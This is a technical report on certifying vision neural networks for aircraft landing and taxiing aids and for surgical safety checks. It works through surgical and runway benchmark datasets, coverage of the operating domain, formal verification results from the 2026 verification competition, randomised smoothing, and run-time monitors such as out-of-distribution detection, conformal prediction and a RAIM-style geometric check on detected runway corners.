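The largest benchmark tests whether a model can judge if the surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety, rather than whether it can outline anatomy. SAGES, the American surgical society that organised the challenge, says that each laboratory previously had its own "ground truth", often from limited or non-expert labelling. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers collected 1,000 videos from 24 countries, each covering the 90 seconds before the surgeon applies the first clip. Candidate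 labellers had to pass an exam, and 27 of 67 did. Each video went to three of the final 20 experts, who judged it against three criteria.

Thirteen teams entered. In this table, the second column is the share of test frames on which all three experts agreed, and the other two are the best scores any team achieved, out of 100:

| Criterion | Experts unanimous | Average precision | Robustness score |
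|---|---|---|---|
| Two, and only two, tubes enter the gallbladder | 77% | 59 | 46 |
| The triangle is clear of fat and fibrous tissue | 73% | 85 | 77 |
| The lower third of the gallbladder is off the liver | 82% | 66 | 48 |

The models did worst on the first criterion, which most directly protects against cutting the wrong duct. Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because the model from the team with the best overall score classified that criterion correctly in 90% of frames. That figure is high largely because most frames do not meet the criterion and the model usually predicted that they did not.

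The robustness score is a model's second-lowest score across ten subsets of the videos, which differ in things like country, camera and use of a robot. Leaving out the lowest score reduces the influence of one unusual result, but a safety assessor would want to see the worst subset first.

Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best systems are approaching expert level because those systems beat an "expert lower bound". This is weak evidence, because the bound represents a hypothetical expert who sides with the minority every time the panel splits. The dataset also leaves out operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because continuing looked unsafe, and those patients probably had the most difficult anatomy.

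A safety check also has to turn frame scores into a single decision about whether to confirm the critical view before the first clip. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, set their model's threshold so that it would wrongly confirm about 10% of inadequate dissections. On the challenge's test videos it wrongly confirmed 25 of 238, close to the target. The error rate was 8.5% (17 of 199) when none of the three experts had accepted the dissection and 21% (8 of 39) when one had. In five of those eight videos, a majority of the experts had found that the two-tube criterion was not met.

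Xiang and colleagues argue that better models could make this worse. A model trained on expert opinion learns to score a dissection by how many surgeons would accept it. As it improves, it gives lower scores to clearly inadequate dissections and higher scores to borderline ones. If 10% of inadequate dissections still pass the threshold, more of those will be borderline. They prove this for an idealised case in which each panel is a random draw from a larger pool of experts.

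The data fit the theory only loosely. Across 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, but the result was barely consistent with there being no relationship. On the test videos, the less accurate of two models confirmed more of them.

A stricter threshold cut the number of wrong confirmations of disputed videos from 8 to 2. It also cut the share of adequate dissections that the model confirmed in time from 35% to 10%, and 7 of the model's 15 confirmations at that threshold were still wrong. These models were weaker than the best challenge entries, so a better model might lose fewer correct confirmations under a stricter threshold.

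### Turning a test set into certification evidence

A regulator would first want to trace each label to its origin. LARD 2.0 supports this well because a file records the camera's position and angle, the runway and the time for every image. But Bougacha and colleagues located the runway corners with a neural network trained on 500 hand-labelled images. An applicant would have to show how accurate that network is, because its errors would become errors in the labels used for scoring.

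Surgical labels are harder to trace. The SAGES dataset does not show which expert made each judgement, so an auditor could not check whether one of them was unusually lenient. In SurgAM, a person marked the point where the surgeon was about to touch the tissue, and a segmentation model drew the supposedly safe region around it. If the surgeon had clipped the wrong duct, a robot trained on that label would learn to make the same mistake.

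The test data also have to be independent of the training data. Splitting by airport or patient prevents the most obvious leaks, but a foundation model may already have been trained on patients in a public test set, because developers often train these models on public surgical video. A maker using such a model would need records of its original training data or, more simply, new test patients. Xiang and colleagues also guarded against tuning a model to the test by locking their code, models and thresholds before downloading the test labels, and then running the test once.

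Coverage of the ODD is the hardest requirement. EASA's objective DM-08 expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with enough completeness and representativeness, but does not specify how much is enough. The usual approach is to divide each condition into intervals, so that every combination of intervals forms a cell, and then check that every cell contains test data. With k intervals for each of d conditions, the number of cells is

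$$N=k^d$$

LARD 2.0's ODD limits six geometric variables, such as distance and descent angle. Dividing each into ten intervals would give a million cells, and the dataset's roughly 29,000 camera positions could fill at most 3% of them. Dividing four more variables the same way (the sun's height, the sun's direction, visibility and runway wetness) would raise the total to 10 billion cells.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to reduce the number:

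1. Combine related conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this does not hide a dangerous difference.
2. Work out which conditions depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety.
4. Divide what remains into cells, with finer intervals for more critical conditions.
5. List the empty cells, run new tests to fill them, and repeat until none are left.

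The method cut the space to be checked by about 60% when tested on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. That system has only five input variables, four of them numerical, and physics determines how the main ones interact. No equation describes which combinations of shadow, worn paint and construction vehicles can appear on a runway. The method also does not handle categories that have no natural order, such as types of runway marking.

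Even if every cell were covered, the evidence would be limited. A cell counts as covered once it contains one data point, but a correct result on one image puts almost no limit on the error rate in that cell. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

EASA's MLEAP study looked for a more general method of assessing whether data are complete and representative. Galibert and colleagues reviewed more than 80 sources, identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties, and tried the most promising methods on tables, images and speech. No method could measure even a few of the factors separately, and every method needed expert interpretation. The study recommends using the ODD to decide which data to collect and the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

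### Which requirements a benchmark can support

The six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to demonstrate are a useful checklist:

| Characteristic | What a benchmark can contribute |
|---|---|
| Match with expected outputs in the development data | Direct evidence, if the labels are accurate |
| Behaviour inside and outside the ODD | Evidence for conditions that have labelled images |
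| Expected error in use | An estimate, if the test images resemble those in service |
| Statistical confidence in the outputs | A check on whether confident answers are usually right |
| Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Results for the changes tested, but no guarantee for others |
| Coverage of valid inputs | A list of which conditions have images and which do not |

A benchmark can provide much of the evidence for a function with an undemanding error limit, such as drawing a box around the runway only as advice to the pilot. Galibert and colleagues suggest that benchmarking and other empirical methods may suit low-criticality applications. For a landing aid that steers the aircraft, a benchmark can rule out a poor network, but it cannot show that failures are rare enough or that the rest of the system would catch them.

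For a surgical robot, a benchmark could help estimate how often the network mislabels a duct, which is one of the numbers needed for a risk analysis under ISO 14971. It cannot measure how often the surgeon would notice the error in time. Even estimating the mislabelling rate would require a better dataset than the ones above, with the common bile duct labelled, scores for each structure, and patients whose surgeons could not obtain the critical view.

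## Formal verification: what can be proved about a vision network

A benchmark tests a network on a finite list of images, so it cannot rule out an error on an image that differs slightly from all of them. Formal verification aims to do this with a mathematical proof. Engineers choose a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x)\in Y$$

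where f is the network. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X with an unacceptable output), or run out of time. X usually contains far too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about whole ranges at once.

### A proof with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network predicts how far a change in brightness, x, will shift a detected runway corner. The brightness change lies between −1 and 1, and the shift, y, must never exceed 1.5 pixels. The network has two neurons:

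$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each neuron and combines the ranges. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the requirement, although the network meets it. The calculation treats the two ranges as independent, but h₁ and h₂ can never both equal 1, because one equals 1 only when x is positive and the other only when x is negative.

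Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both halves meet the requirement, so the whole range does. If one half had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again.

A better bound can make splitting unnecessary. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 in one step. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds like these with branch-and-bound.

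Verification is difficult because there are so many possible branches. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Verification is practical only when the bounds settle most neurons without splitting, and this is much easier to achieve if X is small.

### ACAS Xu: a problem that suited proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of advisories. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It then scores five possible advisories, which range from a strong left turn to no turn.

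In 2017, researchers at Stanford University published ten properties that these networks should have. One is, roughly, that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, each of which gives engineers a specific encounter to investigate.

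The method worked well here because the inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, and check every encounter in those ranges.

Some other aircraft networks have similarly convenient inputs. The networks Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate a part's remaining life from sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, which included rules on how the estimate may change when the readings change.

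### Nobody can write down the set of runway images

An image network takes pixel values as input. Even a grey image of only 8 × 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, almost all of which look like static. To prove that a network always finds the runway, engineers would need a formula that identifies every image containing one. That formula would itself be a perfect runway detector, making the network unnecessary.

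The same is true of the bile duct, with the added problem that experts sometimes disagree about what an image of a dissection shows.

Most researchers therefore prove a weaker property called local robustness. They start with a labelled image and let every pixel change by up to a small amount, ε. The verifier then tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same. Such a proof covers only images close to a labelled one.

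### What current verifiers achieve

The 2026 competition had 3,373 checks in its main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. But almost a third of the checks came from a text classifier with only 30 inputs, so the overall share says little about vision. These are the winner's results on ACAS Xu and six image tasks:

| Task | Weights in the network | Input | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
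|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 numbers | Rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 32 × 56 pixels | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 32 × 32 pixels | Small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Everyday objects (vision transformers) | About 70,000 | 32 × 32 pixels | Pixel changes of 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
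| Object detection (small YOLO) | Not comparable | 52 × 52 pixels | Small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 224 × 224 pixels | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every check on the largest network but left 77 of 200 undecided on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the permitted change. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer tasks, had removed many easy images from them, so these results do not measure the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle.

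Test accuracy can be a misleading guide to robustness. The best of the traffic-sign networks classified 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness checks on these networks, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36.

Engineers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this usually makes it less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

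None of the competition's tasks uses surgical images. The closest runway example is an Airbus network that classifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft.

### Brightness, contrast and camera movement

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) tested the Airbus network, a prototype that classifies 32 × 32 grey images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 neurons and classified 85.3% of test images correctly. The researchers tried to prove that those classifications would stay correct under changes in noise, brightness and contrast.

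Brightness is easier to handle than noise because one number describes it. The researchers added an input b to the front of the network, so that each pixel became

$$x_i = x_i' + b,\qquad -\beta\le b\le\beta$$

where x′ᵢ is the original pixel and β is the largest permitted change. All the pixels move together, whereas noise can change each of the 1,024 pixels separately. Contrast also takes one number, which stretches or shrinks every pixel's difference from an average shade.

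Proofs were slow even for images this small. The time limits were more than six hours per check and 80 hours per image, and 48 of the 1,145 images still timed out in the noise and brightness analysis. The network was much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. That is fairly reassuring, because engineers can reduce some camera noise but cannot control the weather. However, the brightness proofs assume that every pixel changes equally. Real lighting changes are uneven, so the proofs do not cover cases such as a shadow across half a vehicle.

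Camera movement is closer to what happens on an approach. The indoor-object task in the competition uses a detailed 3D scan of each scene to calculate how every pixel could change as the camera moves. The winner settled 94% of the checks overall, but the movements are minute, such as 0.01 mm forwards or backwards. Covering one metre of travel in ranges that small would take 50,000 proofs, and an aircraft at 70 m/s covers a metre in 14 milliseconds.

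*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the geometry of a camera as a network with hand-set weights and joins it to the landing network, so that a verifier can work with the aircraft's position instead of pixels. This works well for the painted outline of a runway, since its shape is known, but geometry alone does not describe glare, dirt or worn paint.

### TaxiNet: replacing the camera with a network

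TaxiNet is a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway while taxiing. It takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's heading error and distance from the centreline, which a conventional controller uses to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The study searched for failures in a flight simulator, a method that can find errors but cannot prove there are none.

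Researchers later built a much smaller version, partly to make verification faster. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network with 32 neurons that switch on and off and an input of 8 × 16 grey pixels. The original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), so the input shrank from 216,000 numbers to 128.

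Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, then replaced the camera with a generator, a network that produces a plausible image for any given position and heading. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Two extra inputs accounted for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Joining the generator to the small taxiing network gave a single network with only four inputs, and the researchers could then verify the whole taxiing system:

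1. They divided all the positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that the joined network could produce.
3. They used the aircraft's equations of motion to find every cell it could reach next.
4. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

The equations in the third step are

$$p\leftarrow p+v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

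where p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m) and Δt the time step.

The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the 20 m wide runway from any starting position, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. If it started with a heading error below 10°, it would reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards, which probably could not turn in time anyway.

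This kind of result is much more useful than local robustness because it is about where the aircraft goes. But it holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also had to narrow the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the limits.

Other tests of TaxiNet suggest how much this matters. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that a version of the network chose the correct position class for the aircraft in only 62% of 11,108 images. That share fell to 25% and 36% in the two classes furthest from the centreline. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), the network correctly recognised a centred, straight aircraft 964 times in bright scenes and mistook it for one heading to a particular side 44 times. In dark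 scenes, it was right 499 times and made that mistake 621 times. A proof based on a generator trained only on bright scenes would not reveal the errors in dark ones.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents better generators for the same task. The generators' extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers. The smallest taxiing generator reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately than the earlier one, with about a fifth as many weights.

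The researchers did not repeat the taxiing proof, but they verified a car that brakes for an obstacle, using 32 × 32 images. With an earlier grey-image generator, their method proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. Most of those failures were not caused by the network, because at the car's maximum braking of 7.9 m/s², no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

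The proof took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. A colour version settled just over 80% of cells in 550 hours. More accurate networks were also harder to verify. Within ten hours, the method verified 120 cells for a simple network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, but only 10 for a larger one whose estimates were off by 0.17 m. An engineer may have to choose between the best-performing network and one simple enough to verify.

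### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this trade-off because it does not look inside the network. In the standard version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer would win with probability of at least p, no change to the original image smaller than

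$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 0.62. This guarantee does not cover changing a single pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1. For a grey image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, it covers a uniform brightness change of only about a sixth of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Stronger noise would increase R but would also make the images harder to recognise.

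The formula is a theorem, but p is estimated from a sample, so each guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A landing approach with 820 frames could have almost one wrong guarantee on average. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so to use it the aircraft's computer would have to run the network 1,000 times per frame, or 10,000 times a second at ten frames a second.

Smoothing works on networks too large for any verifier, which makes it useful for comparing models. Researchers have also applied it to camera movement by randomly moving the camera instead of adding noise to pixels. For certification, though, it is closer to a statistical test than a proof.

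### What credit a proof could earn

Formal proof could contribute most to the robustness requirements, because it covers every input change up to the stated limit, not only those a benchmark tests. Elboher and colleagues report that EASA considers formal verification a likely means of compliance but says current tools are limited in scale and in the properties they can express. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* matches NASA's tools to many of the objectives in an early EASA draft, including one on verifying a model against its requirements and one on robustness.

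An applicant would also have to show that the verifier is correct. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised one tool for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another for 58, and the winner for one. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, against 123 for the next best tool. This result could reflect a breakthrough or a bug, and the task contains too few known counterexamples to tell which. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would help a regulator considerably.

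The proof must also apply to the network used in flight, so the applicant would need to verify the version converted for the aircraft's computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the proof would have to allow for rounding errors.

The main objection is that a proof covers only the images in its input set or those its camera model can produce. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generators match a real camera. Engineers could check the match by collecting real images and measuring whether each is close enough to one the generator can produce. If 10,000 independent images all passed, up to 3 in 10,000 future images could still fall outside the proof, by the same 3/n rule that limits ordinary testing. Formal verification therefore cannot show that a vision system fails only once in a billion hours unless the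 camera model is that reliable.

One important advantage of formal verification over ordinary testing is that engineers who retrain the network can rerun the verifier without collecting the images again. This is possible because the evidence about the camera model does not depend on the network.

This would be harder in surgery, where the generator would have to cover variation between patients as well as lighting and camera position. If engineers checked the generator against 50 patients and it covered all of them, about 6% of future patients could still have anatomy that the proof does not cover.

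## Run-time monitors and independent backups

Tests and proofs both leave some images uncovered, so engineers also have to plan for the network misreading an image during a flight or an operation. In the usual design, a simpler component checks the output of a complex one, such as a vision network, and a safe fallback takes over if the check fails. Engineers hope to assure the checker and the fallback by conventional methods and need less assurance for the network.

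The idea of pairing a run-time monitor with an independent backup is older than deep learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to the "Simplex" architecture. Control engineers proposed Simplex in 1998, and one of them later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

### The aircraft standard

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269, and calls the method run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into five components. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to a camera-based landing aid:

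| Component | Job | In a landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Performs the task without full assurance | Estimates the aircraft's position from the image |
| Input manager | Checks that incoming data are valid and consistent | Compares data from the camera, altimeter and inertial sensors |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a response | Tests whether the estimated position is credible |
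| Switch | Connects exactly one source to the output | Sends the autopilot either the camera's guidance or the fallback's |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Climbs away using conventional sensors |

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a failure of the complex function would call for level A, the other four components have to meet level A. The complex function itself does not need full assurance.

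The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_R the set in which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the system may operate only in

$$D=D_M\cap D_R$$

the conditions that belong to both sets. The designer must either fill any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation there.

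ASTM's main example is a ground-collision avoidance system like the one on US Air Force F-16s. Here the "complex function" is the human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

That monitor can compare the aircraft's path with a terrain map, but a monitor for a camera-based landing aid has no equally good reference. An aircraft with a second trustworthy source of position data would have little need for the camera. Monitors for perception therefore have to rely on indirect signs that something is wrong.

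ASTM wrote the standard with unmanned aircraft in mind, although it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It lets a maker upgrade the complex function with fewer changes to the approval, which would help when a neural network is retrained. However, the maker would still have to show that the monitor can detect the retrained network's errors. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk but recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

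### When going around or stopping is unsafe

An aircraft on approach can go around, which means climbing away and trying again. At first this requires only measurements of height, speed and attitude, which conventional sensors provide. But the aircraft loses some height before it starts to climb. On a 3° approach at 70 m/s, it descends at 3.7 m/s. If the monitor and autopilot take two seconds to react, and the aircraft then accelerates upward at 0.1 g, it loses about 14 m.

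The aircraft crosses the runway threshold at a height of about 16 m, so if an alarm sounds after that point, its wheels may touch the ground. This is usually harmless on a runway, but the alarm may have sounded because the aircraft is not over the runway.

Going around can also return the crew to the same problem. If they were using the camera because the satellite signals and radio beam had failed, both will probably still be unavailable on the next approach, when the aircraft has less fuel. A diversion helps only if a suitable airport is within range. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone that ends its flight over unpopulated land if it leaves its permitted area. No passenger aircraft could use that fallback.

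Some robots, such as wheeled robots on level floors, are normally safe once they stop, so a backup system only needs to stop them. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety program that stops a nuclear-site inspection robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. They formally verified the program's decision-making.

A clip applier that has not yet touched anything can also stop fairly safely. But if it stops while gripping an artery, the patient's breathing keeps moving the tissue and may tear the vessel. If scissors stop partway through an artery whose clip is loose, the patient bleeds until someone acts.

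The right fallback therefore changes from step to step. The robot might hold still, release the tissue, withdraw or hand over to the surgeon. None of these can undo a cut, so the monitor has to finish checking the duct's identity before the blades close.

### Is the image familiar?

Valentin and colleagues (2026) note that EASA's guidance covers monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Ordinary code handles part of the input check. For example, it can use conventional sensors to establish whether the aircraft's height and attitude are inside the ODD, but those sensors cannot detect dirt on the lens or an unusual shadow on the runway.

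Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike those used in training. A common method summarises each image as a list of numbers, z, often taken from inside the network. Engineers calculate the average μ of these lists over familiar images and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The monitor then measures how far a new image is from the average:

$$d=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

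One method rejects the image if d is above a threshold. Another runs several networks on the same image and rejects it if their outputs differ too much.

"Unfamiliar" is hard to define, as Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The models then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles.

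Even a perfect novelty detector would miss important errors. A parallel runway looks like the runways in the training data, and a common bile duct can look like an ordinary cystic duct. Both images are familiar, so the detector would accept them. It could also reject an unusual image that the network would have processed correctly.

### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

A network can also estimate its own error. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues trained a network to output two numbers for each corner coordinate, a position μ and an uncertainty σ in pixels. For a true position y, the loss for one coordinate is essentially

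$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

Suppose the network misses by 4 pixels. With a σ of 1 the loss is 8, with a σ of 4 it is 1.9, and with a σ of 20 it is 3.0. Training therefore penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

The uncertainties matched the actual errors well on 1,261 validation images but were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. However, σ may still be far too small on unfamiliar images, where its accuracy matters most for the monitor.

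Conformal prediction turns past errors into a guarantee without assuming that they follow a bell curve. Engineers take n approaches that they did not use in training and record a score for each, such as the largest corner error, s. They sort the scores and let q be the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the next approach,

$$P(s_{n+1}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha$$

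With 999 approaches and an α of 1%, q is the 990th smallest score. If the new approach's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new approaches together would not change their joint probability. A new camera or an unusually hazy season can break this assumption. Treating correlated frames as separate data points can also break it, but scoring each approach as a whole avoids that problem.

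The guarantee is also an average over all approaches, so the failure rate for a crew landing in haze can be much higher than the overall rate. If 90% of approaches are clear and the limit holds on all of them, it can fail on 10% of the hazy approaches and still hold 99% of the time overall.

The method still requires enormous amounts of data. Engineers need at least 1/α − 1 calibration approaches to obtain a finite limit. An α of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 approaches, and an α of one in a billion requires almost a billion.

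Engineers can make the error limit adapt to each image by using the error divided by σ as the score. The limit is then qσ, and the monitor could reject any image whose limit exceeds two pixels. But the 99% guarantee covers accepted and rejected images together. If the monitor accepts only 20% of images, up to 5% of the accepted images could have errors above their limits.

### Do the corners fit a real runway?

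Satellite navigation receivers can detect a faulty satellite by checking whether all their distance measurements fit a single position. Valentin and colleagues adapted this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), to runway corners in 2025:

1. The network outputs a position and an uncertainty for each of the four corners.
2. Software finds the camera position and orientation that best fit them, giving less weight to uncertain corners.
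3. It calculates where the real corners would appear from that position.
4. It measures the remaining mismatch and rejects the estimate if the mismatch is too large.

After a correction for the fitting, the mismatch is

$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\left(\frac{r_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where r_j is the remaining difference in coordinate j. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the camera's position and orientation use up six of them, so two are left for checking. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the false-alarm rate for a threshold t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 gives 1%.

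The researchers tested the check on a fault they had seen in the network, which had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They simulated this fault for all the validation images, and the values of T were clearly separated from those for normal predictions. This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of fault, at one size.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurate the uncertainties are. If each σ should be 20% larger, T is 1.44 times too high, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4%.

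More fundamentally, the check cannot detect errors that look like a different camera position. For example, if the network makes the whole runway slightly too large, the corners look almost exactly as they would from a closer aircraft. When all eight coordinates have independent errors of equal size, on average three-quarters of the total squared error goes into the estimated position and orientation, and only a quarter appears in T. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and becomes impossible when they are perfectly correlated.

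The check would also accept a parallel runway of the same size, which would put the aircraft's estimated position off by the distance between the two runways. About 64% of the images in LARD 2.0 come from airports with parallel runways. In their 2026 experiments, Valentin and colleagues indicated which runway the network should find by painting a small coloured square in the corner of the image. If the network picked the wrong runway despite that cue, the geometry alone would not reveal the mistake.

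Inertial sensors might reveal it, but without satellite signals, a typical airliner's inertial position can drift by about a nautical mile an hour. After ten minutes, the error could be about 300 m, as much as the distance between some parallel runways.

More information would strengthen the check. If the network marked 12 points on the runway, 18 of the 24 coordinates would be available for checking. If inertial sensors supplied the orientation, five of the original eight coordinates would be available.

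The arithmetic is simple enough to implement in conventional level A software, but the σ values still come from the network. A maker would have to show that those values are trustworthy, or replace them with fixed limits justified separately.

### Did the network find runway features?

In the 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues examined the internal workings of the network, a vision transformer that divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They used an algorithm to break these descriptions down into 512 recurring features, with at most eight active in any patch. Some features responded to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the textures of a particular simulator.

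They measured how often each feature appeared in images from four sources, then labelled the half whose rates varied least between sources "content" and the other half "style". The part of the network that locates the corners gave about 82% of its weight to content features. A version trained from scratch gave them about 80% but had a mean error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first version. A high share of content features therefore does not guarantee accuracy.

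The monitor checks which features are active. It rejects an image by default, and each selected feature can only count toward accepting it. Using 34 of the 512 features, it achieved an AUROC of 0.96, which means it would score a random acceptable image higher than a random unacceptable one 96% of the time.

The test was artificial because the acceptable images were crops that contained the runway, and the unacceptable ones were crops from the same scenes that contained none of its four corners. The result shows that the monitor can usually recognise when the runway is missing, but not whether it can detect that a corner is ten pixels off or that the wrong runway was chosen.

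A feature that depends on clear skies could also be mislabeled as content if all four image sources show clear skies. The monitor reads the same internal numbers as the corner-finder, so a fault that corrupts them could affect both. Unlike a simple novelty score, however, the monitor shows engineers which expected features were missing.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold. A strict one rejects more good estimates, and a lenient one accepts more bad ones. Suppose a landing aid is dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 1,000, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 makes one decision per approach. If the scores for good and bad approaches follow bell curves of equal width, 100,000 approaches would give:

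| Share of good approaches rejected | Needless go-arounds | Dangerous approaches missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 44 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 5 |
| 44% | 44,000 | 1 |

With one landing per two-hour flight, the limit for a major failure condition is one in 50,000 landings, or two in this example's 100,000. Only the last setting meets that limit, and it rejects almost half of all good approaches. For a catastrophic failure condition, the monitor could miss only about two in every million dangerous approaches.

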